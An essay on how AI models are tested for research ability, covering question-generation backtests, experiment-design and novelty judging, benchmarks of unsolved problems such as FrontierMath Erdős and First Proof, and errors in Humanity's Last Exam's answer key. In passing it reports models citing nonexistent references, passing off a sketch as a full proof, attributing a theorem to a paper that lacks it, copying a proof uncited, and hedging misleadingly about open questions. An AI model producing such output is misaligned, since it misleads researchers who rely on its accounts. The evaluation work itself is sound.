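Riemer and Peter are right that the bar exam's record with people doesn't automatically apply to models. People who pass tend to have other abilities too, because all of these come from years of study and practice, but a model may be able to pass without having the other abilities. Riemer and Peter also say that optimising a model for a benchmark only makes it better at that specific test. The AI co-mathematician's result on FrontierMath is hard to reconcile with this, because the system solved 23 problems that its developers had never seen. Its skill carried over at least to new problems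 of the same kind, though this doesn't show that it would carry over to research.

Thomas Wolf's evidence is his own career and a few famous scientists who struggled as students. He cites Einstein, who failed his first attempt at the entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but Einstein was 16, younger than the usual applicants, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf's own experience is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everyone in a selective doctoral programme is good at exams, so exam results can't explain much of the difference between them. Exam results might still explain a lot of the difference between those students and everyone else, just as height matters in basketball even though it is a poor guide to which professional is best.

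Wolf also sets a very high standard. He is looking for paradigm shifts, which he thinks happen once or twice a year, and he calls the rest of scientific progress "mostly noise". He considers move 37, a celebrated and unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, a good student's answer to a question posed by the rules of the game. Fortune (2025) reports him saying a few months later that the bigger challenge is to invent a game like Go. He expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't count either.

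Almost all working scientists fail to meet this standard, including Wolf by his own account. The argument contains two claims. The first is that exams leave out skills ordinary researchers use every week, such as choosing a question and noticing that it is a bad one. The second is that models cannot start scientific revolutions. Someone could accept the first claim and think the second matters little for whether models will soon be useful in a laboratory.

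### Well-posed subproblems

Defenders of question sets can reply that much of research is solving well-posed subproblems, such as predicting a reaction or proving a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a theorem). These subproblems are similar to the questions in HLE and FrontierMath, and a model that can answer such questions would save researchers a lot of work.

The time a model would save depends on how much of a project consists of well-posed subproblems. If they take up 80% of the time and the model solves them instantly, the project takes a fifth as long. If they take up half the time, it takes half as long. Either way, the remaining time goes to work the exam doesn't test, and solving subproblems faster doesn't reduce it.

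The reply also assumes that someone has already broken the project into pieces. This takes judgement, and some of the pieces may not be solvable. For example, a lemma that would complete a proof may be false, and a model trained on questions that have answers might try to prove it anyway.

One way to combine the two sides is to let people choose the questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a system that proposes hypotheses for research goals set by experts. In a small evaluation covering 11 goals, the experts who set them ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary models and rated each for novelty and impact. Their judgments can show whether specialists find the proposals useful for a goal they already have, but not whether the system would have found a goal worth pursuing.

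An arrangement like this also needs a different kind of test. Katherine Collins, who commented on HLE in *Nature* with Joshua Tenenbaum in 2026, has since co-written an article in *Science* on other ways to evaluate AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Beyond the Turing test*, the article is about whether working with AI empowers people, and whether it supports their thinking or leads them to rely on it too much and lose skills. Testing a model alone doesn't measure these effects on people.

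### Grading questions by what happened next

Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it doesn't know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, built a similar test for astronomy. A system writes research questions using only papers from before a certain date, and its questions are then checked against what astronomers did afterwards.

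The pilot uses 2,512 papers published through 2020 and 1,891 published from 2021 to 2026. Once a system has written its questions, nobody may edit them. For each question, a program finds the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are closest to it in meaning. A language model then reads them and labels the question as answered, partially addressed, posed by others but still open, or not addressed. It separately labels whether later work supported or refuted the question's premise. Mao counts a refuted premise as a success, because the question pointed to a belief among astronomers that turned out to be wrong.

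Mao first tried ten questions from a system that maps the evidence in earlier papers. Later papers had answered two of them, partly addressed seven and independently posed the other one. One of the ten cast doubt on a finding that the planet HD 209458b has very little water, and three later analyses refuted that finding.

A larger trial shows that a high engagement rate is easy to get. Later papers engaged with 73% of questions made by filling in templates at random, and with 96% of those from a language model that Mao simply asked for questions. At a 96% rate, a set of ten questions would score ten out of ten about two times in three. Mao therefore does not claim that the ten-question system is better than the others, and estimates that it would take about 209 questions from each to tell.

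The more useful comparison is the share of questions that later papers answered. In sets of 125, this was 15% for the language model alone and 39% for a method that starts from the structure of the evidence in earlier papers. Later work refuted the premises of 13% of the second method's questions and none of the language model's. Mao explains that the language model had learned which topics are popular but not which specific questions were about to be settled. The later papers may also have been in the model's training data, so Mao repeated the test with four cutoff dates, the last of which left a period after the model's training ended. The evidence-based method still did better.

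These percentages depend heavily on who does the labelling. Mao had two people and five language models label the same 90 items, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often two raters agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people reached only 0.17. If chance alone would make them agree half the time, they would have agreed about 58% of the time. The leading language models agreed with one another much more, at 0.60, so checking only the models' agreement would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they are. The comparisons between methods held up under three different judges, which makes them more trustworthy than any single percentage.

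Later papers can show which method's questions astronomers went on to work on, without anyone judging how interesting a question sounds, but not whether a question was worth asking. Astronomers may neglect a good question because nobody has the right telescope, or answer a dull one because it is easy. Five years is also too short to judge fairly the revolutionary questions Wolf cares about most. Few astronomers accepted Copernicus's proposal in the decades after he published it.

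Some of these problems come from using the past, so Mao has also published 200 questions from four methods. The questions were fixed in August 2026 and are to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no model can have read yet.

### Asking for a result that would prove the idea wrong

A good research question also needs a way to find the answer. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, use a benchmark called Lit2Test to test whether models can devise one. Each of its 200 tasks gives a model four related papers that leave some tension unresolved. In one task, a paper on long documents reports that a model invents fewer facts if it retrieves the relevant passages before reasoning about them. Another reports that retrieving more text is enough. The model being tested has to propose an experiment that would help settle the matter.

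The proposal must have six parts: a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, a minimal test, a decisive measurement, a result that would support the hypothesis, and a result that would refute it. The last part is meant to stop a model from proposing something that sounds good but that no observation could count against.

Four models each wrote a proposal for every task, which gave 1,200 pairs to compare. A fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each pair twice with the order swapped. It picked the same winner both times in 950 pairs. In the other 250, it picked different winners or declared at least one tie, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues left these pairs out of the ranking. GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pairs and with a second judge from another company.

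Three human annotators also judged 90 pairs. They clearly preferred the top two models, which won 80.5% and 77.5% of their comparisons, to the bottom two, which won 23.3% and 21.4%. But the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one or two comparisons out of about 45 each. The human results therefore support the split into two groups but are weak evidence for the order within them.

The requirement to name a refuting result had almost no effect on the ranking. When the judge scored each quality separately, it scored the two proposals differently on falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgements, and falsifiability was the only deciding quality in one. The judge could recognise a bad refuting result, since it preferred the intact proposal all 40 times when the researchers spoiled the other proposal's. All four models could apparently write an acceptable refuting result when told to, and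 they differed more in whether they could design a small, feasible experiment.

Lit2Test can therefore show which models write better plans for an experiment, in the judges' opinion, but not which plans would work, because nobody ran the experiments. The researchers also helped the models a good deal by choosing four papers that leave a disagreement a small experiment could resolve, much as an examiner chooses a question that has an answer. A scientist would have to find those papers in the literature first.

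### Language models as judges of novelty

A question that looks original to a non-specialist may be familiar to everyone in the field. Specialists are expensive, so many researchers use language models to judge novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested how well this works. They reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 published computer science papers, then had models write new questions based on the earlier work those papers cited. Language models scored both sets of questions on originality, non-obviousness and whether they addressed a real gap.

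The language models rated the model-written questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the authors' questions, especially when they saw both together. Human experts preferred the authors' questions and found many of the model-written ones too narrow or too close to a single earlier paper, a fault the language models often missed unless asked about it directly.

Part of the language models' preference may come from how the test counts wins. Each model wrote five questions, and the highest-scoring one was compared with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and ties were impossible, the model would win five times out of six. A high win rate alone is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the disagreement with the experts is stronger evidence.

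The experts' preference also has limits as evidence. The questions they preferred came from highly cited papers, so those questions had already led to successful research. A language model had also reconstructed them from the finished papers, and a question can look better once somebody has found a good answer to it. The experts can show that the model-written questions compare badly with some of the field's most successful ones. Showing that they are worse than the questions a typical researcher considers day to day would require a different comparison.

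### Knowing that a question is open and saying so

A researcher with an idea often wants to know whether anyone has already studied it, which is a simpler question than how novel it is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 questions taken from papers newly accepted at a machine learning conference. The papers appeared after the models were trained. The models could search for earlier work but could not find the papers that answered the questions.

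Zyskind asked the model in two ways. In the first, the model answered as it would for any user about to start a project. In the second, it was given the papers it had found and had to answer YES or NO to whether the question had been studied. Two other language models then read the first set of answers and decided whether each plainly called the question open.

| Model | Judged unstudied when forced to choose | Plainly called open in ordinary answer | Gap in points |
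|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

Astra classified 39 of the 40 questions correctly but plainly labeled only three of them as open. Most of its other answers were hedged and described the question as open but mostly resolved by earlier work.

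The 98% means little on its own, because all 40 questions were open and a model that always answered NO would have scored 100%. Zyskind also tested the models on a mixture of studied and open questions, where Astra scored 96% with both kinds weighted equally. When the models had the paper that answered a question, they said plainly in 88 to 100% of ordinary answers that the question had been studied.

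The hedging seems to come largely from closely related papers. When Zyskind swapped the closest paper for one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Models also exaggerated how much the related papers had done. On the 40 conference questions, 34 of 43 claims that a paper nearly answered the question were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

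It's unclear how much harm this would do. Zyskind had other language models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue the project, and only one of 240 answers led them to advise dropping it. After a hedged answer, the models were much more likely to recommend explaining what the project would add, which is often sensible advice. Real researchers might react differently.

The test relies on conference acceptance to show that a question was open, which is good but imperfect evidence because reviewers can miss earlier work. Most of the questions are also about machine learning. Language models labelled the answers, and although the two labellers usually agreed, Mao's results show that agreement between models can make labels look more reliable than they are. Because an open question can be trivial, a model's ability to recognise unstudied questions doesn't establish that it can recognise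 ones worth studying.

Zyskind also tried a simple fix, building the answer from the model's own YES or NO judgement and its separate checks of the papers. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Astra evidently already had the ability, but a user asking in the ordinary way would rarely have seen it.

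## The case for testing models on unsolved problems

The most direct way to test whether a model can produce a new result is to give it a problem that nobody has solved. Any correct solution is then new, and when researchers first pose the problem, no answer exists for the model to recall or look up.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UQ* that unsolved questions are also more realistic. Exam writers tend to make questions harder by making them more artificial, while the questions people ask chatbots are mostly easy. An unanswered question that someone asked because they needed the answer is usually both hard and worth solving.

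A model trained on a great deal of text still has an advantage on open problems. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* explains, a model can't reproduce a complete solution from print, because there isn't one, but it may reach one by recombining known results. Doing so can be legitimate research-level mathematics, but it can be hard to judge how much of a solution was already in the literature.

A fixed set of open problems also gives a success rate, because it counts failures as well as successes. When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, outsiders rarely know how many other problems the model tried. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

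Marking answers without an answer key is difficult and can take an expert days for a hard problem. Researchers have tried to address this in four ways: having other models screen the answers before experts read them, writing programs that check a proposed object, using problems whose solvers have kept their answers secret, and requiring proofs in Lean.

### Screening by other models

Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people answer one another's questions. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had drawn many views and votes. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question. A second model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right. This left 7,685 questions, from which human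 reviewers chose 500.

Most of the 500 questions are about mathematics and science. An unanswered question isn't necessarily unsolved. For example, some of the science fiction questions describe a half-remembered plot and ask for the book's title, which its author could supply. Nie and colleagues accept that somebody may have solved a question elsewhere.

Using models to mark answers to unsolved problems relies on the idea that checking an answer to a hard question is easier than finding one. One test of this idea used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where the answer key shows whether the checker was right. The model o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time.

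That comparison makes the checker look better than it is. In the main test of checking methods, the published percentages imply that only 65 of 500 answers were right. A checker that rejected every answer would have been correct 87% of the time, more often than any method Nie and colleagues tried. A better measure is precision, the share of accepted answers that are right.

Their standard checker, which they call a validator, has three stages. It first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is unfavourable. With o3 as the checker, precision on HLE was 31%. The most precise validator combined o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 40%. It accepted 40 of the 500 answers, of which 16 were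 right, and rejected the other 49 right answers.

Validators also ranked models unreliably. Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators, and four of the models came first under at least one validator. Simple validators overrated answers from models made by their own company, but the three-stage version with o3 largely removed this bias.

On the 500 unsolved questions, the best model's answers passed the validator 15% of the time. Answers to 144 questions passed in all, and people with relevant expertise checked 91 of them. Ten were right, six of them in mathematics. This precision of 11% is about a third of the o3 validator's precision on HLE. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references, which the validator did not detect.

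The 15% therefore measures how often another model accepted an answer as right. If the unchecked answers were right as often as the checked ones, all the models together would have solved about 16 of the 500 questions, or 3%. The true figure could be higher, because on HLE the o3 validator rejected about two-thirds of the right answers, and nobody has looked for right answers among those rejected in UQ.

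### Programs that check an object

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of unsolved problems built so that a program can check solutions. According to *SqueezeBench* (2026), a paper on another mathematics benchmark, the collection began as a pilot in January 2026 and grew to 50 problems on 31 July.

One of Epoch AI's problems is about genus 2 curves, which are given by equations that set *y*² equal to a polynomial in *x* of degree five or six. Each curve has an associated set of points that can be added together. The task is to find a curve with rational coefficients and a nonzero rational point in this set such that *p* copies of the point add up to zero, for some prime *p* of at least 31. Nobody had found such a curve and point when Epoch AI listed the problem, but a computer can check a proposed answer by doing the additions.

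A mathematician who contributes a problem has to supply the checking program and its test cases, an exact statement of the problem for the AI system, and an account of the problem's history and significance. According to the call for contributors on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, payment is based on how much work this takes, which usually depends on how complex the program is.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts at a problem, with a budget of one million output tokens per attempt, and can use Python, a command line and web search. If the checking program accepts a solution, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page, but adds the solution to the headline total only after a mathematician confirms it. A mathematician may notice a loophole in the problem statement that the program allows.

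Epoch AI chose problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and an editorial board of mathematicians helped it judge how significant each one is. Board member Thomas Bloom says tastes differ so widely that the best one can realistically hope for is problems that are reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians.

Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. A company with access can test as many candidate solutions as it likes, so a solution announced by OpenAI could have taken far more than four attempts. It would still be a solution, but poor evidence of how often the model succeeds.

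The method also leaves out most problems that ask for a proof that something holds in every case, since no single object can establish that. For problems that seek the largest or smallest possible value of something, a program can instead check whether a submission beats the best known value. *SqueezeBench* cites FrontierShift, a collection of 167 problems that uses this rule. The rule rewards partial progress, though a tiny improvement on a record may take more computing than insight.

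### Answers kept under seal

Mathematicians can test models' proofs by posing problems they have already solved themselves and keeping their solutions secret until the test is over. First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, works this way. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, poses ten questions that the mathematicians had solved in their own research, with proofs of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later.

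These questions test rediscovery, because the people who wrote them already know the answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) also uses rediscovery for a benchmark that accompanies its collection of open problems. First Proof's organisers say they test only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and the framework.

Even encrypted answers can leak. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro answered his question by citing the sketch as if it were a detailed proof.

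The organisers' comments on the models' attempts show why marking required experts. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process whose long-run behaviour follows a certain formula, and ruled out processes defined by the formula itself. The models used a standard recipe that works for any formula and builds it into the process, so their solution was correct but trivial. Mohammed Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap in a geometry proof but found it only after careful reading. The model had assumed that it could surround the edges and corners of a shape with regions that do not overlap, although every edge ends at a corner. Tamara Kolda found the best answer to her question better than her own. Its main idea was already in a paper that the model had not cited.

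Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' tests. Outside groups using public models solved only one additional problem. OpenAI appeared to solve five with an internal model, and Google DeepMind appeared to solve six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's solutions. Together the two companies solved up to eight.

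It was unclear how much of this the models had done alone. Google reported no human intervention. OpenAI, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, described "limited human supervision" and said its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

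### First Proof as a formal benchmark

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and accepted only systems built on public models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction.

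The verdicts add up as follows:

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and technical faults also disrupted Momus. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and both produced passing solutions to the same five problems. ProofCouncil, using mostly the same model, produced passing solutions to two problems that neither the UCLA harness nor the single prompt solved.

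One of these two, on the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation, is the best evidence in the batch that a model can produce something new. The problem had taken its three authors four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Other passes are weaker evidence of originality. Richard Schwartz adapted one problem from his recent theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof into the new setting. One followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. Even when an answer is kept secret, a closely related proof may be in print.

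The time people had spent on a problem poorly predicted how the systems would do on it. Two systems gave essentially flawless solutions to a lattice problem that had taken its authors four to five months of serious effort. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth thinks took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its claimed proof of Guth's result on an equivalent theorem that it attributed to one of his earlier papers, but that paper contains no such theorem.

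The third batch followed in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra by itself solved seven for $36, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none for about $2,000. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other two systems, MerLean and Anthropic's Siege, solved four and three problems respectively.

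Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a blank answer could score higher than a wrong proof. Siege left five problems blank. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that MerLean, which also ran on Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did without a harness.

First Proof reports a gain of two problems since June for both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. ProofCouncil's gain seems to include the problem it lost to server errors. With only ten problems, a system that solves 60% of such problems in the long run will score between four and eight in nine batches out of ten. OpenAI's rise from five to seven could easily be luck, especially since the problems were new and the page limit for the human proofs had risen from eight to twelve.

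### FrontierMath Erdős

Using thirty referees for ten problems takes a lot of expert time. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a computer can check every step instead, even if nobody has solved the problem before. Epoch AI used this method for FrontierMath Erdős, which it announced on 1 September 2026.

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom has catalogued 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were unsolved at the time of the announcement. Many had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once somebody made a modest effort, while others became central to whole fields. Solving "an Erdős problem" may therefore be a minor achievement or a remarkable one. Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick his favourite unsolved problems, those he thought both significant and difficult, and he chose 68. By his rough estimate, AI had solved three to five Erdős problems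 of this calibre by August 2026.

One example is Problem 548, which *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of mathematics written in Lean, identifies as the Erdős–Sós conjecture. The conjecture is that any network on *n* points with more than (*k* − 1)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* links, where a tree is a connected network without loops.

A model gets one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It has no internet access but can use computer algebra software and an offline collection of mathematics papers. An attempt succeeds only if the model produces a Lean proof or disproof that passes a checker designed to withstand cheating.

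Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra had more to spend on each attempt than the $300 the rules allow. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the model's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. They would also have failed within the limit, so the mistake affects only problem 1, which Astra disproved for $405. Epoch AI left that problem out of the score.

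### One attempt at $300 and many attempts for more

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and varying setups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
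| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made 172 attempts at the remaining problems, two to five on most of them, and all failed. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000. Epoch AI puts the cost of the benchmark run itself at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 budgets of $300. At Astra's actual prices, the failures in that run alone would cost more than $35,000.

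The 3% estimates how often Astra solves a problem of this calibre in one attempt at a fixed price. All five models worked under the same rules, so readers can compare their scores. The five solutions show what Astra can do with more money and more attempts. They can't serve as a score, because no other model was given the same chance and Epoch AI varied the budget, setup and number of attempts from problem to problem. The successful attempts at problems 1, 548 and 571 each cost more than $300.

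Lean can identify a correct proof without an answer key, so even one success in three attempts gives a mathematician a proof she can use. She also has to pay for the failed attempts, which bring the total to about $44,000 per problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

The repeated attempts also help with a weakness of the main result, which is that it rests on only two solutions. The Wilson interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 1% to 10%, and for a model with no solutions it runs from 0% to about 5%. Because these ranges overlap, the benchmark run alone is not enough to show that Astra is better than the others. But Astra solved problem 74 on all six attempts and problem 126 on all four, so those successes were not flukes. The other four models tried each of these problems only once, and one of them might succeed on a second attempt.

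### Formalisation, selection and later contamination

A model that finds a proof still has to write it in Lean, which can take much more work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. In some of the failures on FrontierMath Erdős, the model may therefore have found an argument but been unable to formalise it within its budget, so the scores may understate how much mathematics the models can do.

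An error in a formal statement could push a score the other way. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement matches Erdős's original problem. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18. These 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and is looking for outside reviewers. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the solutions came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

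Epoch AI calls the choice of problems "highly subjective" because it rests on one mathematician's taste. Another expert might have chosen 68 problems of which Astra would have solved none, or ten. Although Erdős had wide interests, his problems are not a representative sample of all mathematics. Epoch AI expects progress on them to correlate with progress in mathematics generally, but is not certain that it will.

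Contamination was impossible at the start but becomes more likely with each published solution. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page (Epoch AI, 2026). None of the models tested so far could have learned those solutions in training, because their latest published knowledge cutoff is June 2026. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. But Astra's five solutions are among the 17, so if Epoch AI dropped all 17, Astra would score 0% on the remaining 51, the same as the four models it beat.

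## How much of a score reflects errors in the answer key

Marking a closed-ended question depends on its answer key, whereas Lean can check a proof of an open problem without one. The language model that marks HLE can't correct a wrong key, because Phan and colleagues instruct it not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, and to judge only whether the model's answer matches the key.

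### Why filtering concentrates mistakes

Filtering against models keeps out easy questions, but it doesn't distinguish hard questions from faulty ones. Suppose a contributor writes an easy question but works out the wrong answer. Every model answers correctly, but none matches the key, so the software reports that they all failed and the contributor gets no hint of the mistake. If reviewers miss it too, the question goes into the exam and may win a prize.

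HLE's own numbers show how large the effect could be. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models, and about 13,000 passed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 had a wrong key and that all of these passed. The share of faulty questions after filtering, *f*, is then the share before filtering, *e*, divided by the share of all drafts that passed, *q*:

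$$f = \frac{e}{q} = \frac{0.05}{13{,}000/70{,}000} \approx 0.27$$

3,500 faulty drafts would make up 27% of the questions that reached reviewers. Only 9,500 of the 66,500 sound drafts, or one in seven, would have passed.

Better filtering models increase the share of faulty questions because they remove more of the sound drafts, and models that solved every sound draft would leave only faulty ones. If the filtering models had solved 95% of the sound drafts instead of 86%, only 3,325 sound drafts would have passed, and more than half of the remaining questions would have been faulty.

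Besides the 5%, the 27% depends on each attempt being a separate question and on no model ever matching a wrong key. But contributors could revise a question and try again, and a sound question might need several attempts while one with a wrong key would usually pass the first time. If contributors averaged two attempts per question, there would have been 35,000 questions, and the faulty ones would make up about 13% of those that passed. Models also sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor, and for exact-answer questions a single match was enough to exclude the question.

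Expert review then lowers the share of faulty questions, by an amount that depends on how well reviewers can spot them. If reviewers had been no more likely to reject a faulty question than a sound one, the share would have stayed at 27%. To lower it to 15%, they would have had to keep faulty questions at half the rate of sound ones. That seems achievable for vague or contradictory questions, which a specialist can spot quickly. It is harder for a wrong number at the end of a long calculation, because checking was limited to five minutes.

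After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and paid students at leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They also removed questions that seemed easy to look up, which they identified as those a model got right with web search and wrong without it. This check would rarely catch a question whose key contradicts the published sources, because searching would lead the model to an answer that doesn't match the key. The check may therefore have removed mostly sound questions. Scores hardly changed afterwards, so the effect was probably small.

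### The FutureHouse audit and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, compared HLE's chemistry and biology answers with published research. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only questions in these subjects. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how the question was interpreted. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29%, and FutureHouse put the margin of error at 3.7 percentage points either way.

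An AI agent did part of the audit, so some of the contradictions may come from papers that it misread or failed to find. FutureHouse also had some incentive to find a striking result, since the audit promoted its agent. But Ríos attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions, and the calculation above shows that the error rate could be near 30% even if contributors were not very careless.

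HLE's organisers replied in an appendix to their revised paper. They had run two audits before release, each on 300 questions, with reviewers from leading American research universities. The first audit identified types of question that were often faulty, such as those that relied on rounded numbers or came from contributors with few accepted questions. The organisers removed or revised similar questions, then drew a new sample for the second audit, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions. With 300 questions, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way.

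The organisers also commissioned a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%, 11 points below FutureHouse's figure. Most of the gap comes from the counting rule. The organisers used several reviewers per question and let the question's author answer objections. When they instead counted a question as disputed if any reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

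It helps to have more than one reviewer for each question. In several cases, the organisers say, confirming the answer depended on something only one reviewer knew about, such as a decades-old paper. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to verify in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

The last two points are weaker as a defence of the key. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can catch the contributor's mistake. HLE's rules also required an answer that specialists would accept, so a question that specialists still dispute is faulty even if the key turns out to be right. Contributors also have a stake in defending their questions, because an accepted question made them co-authors. The 18% is probably the better estimate of how many answers in the key are wrong.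 The 25% is a better guide to how many questions a competent specialist might reasonably answer differently.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is the most thorough check so far and covers all 2,500 questions. The researchers, who work at Alibaba and its Qwen team, found 668 questions (27%) sound as written, repaired and re-checked 1,143 (46%), and marked the remaining 689 (28%) as uncertain.

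Many of the repairs fixed only the contributor's written explanation, which the grader never uses. The uncertain group also includes questions that the team lacked the expertise to settle. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and placed most doubtful questions from the humanities and engineering in the uncertain group. The results therefore do not show that 73% of HLE is wrong.

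Some of the errors are clear. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and the key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve's control centre is. Another question asked for the dimension of a certain space attached to *n*-dimensional projective space. The key gave a plausible formula that fails for small values of *n*, and the correct answer is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

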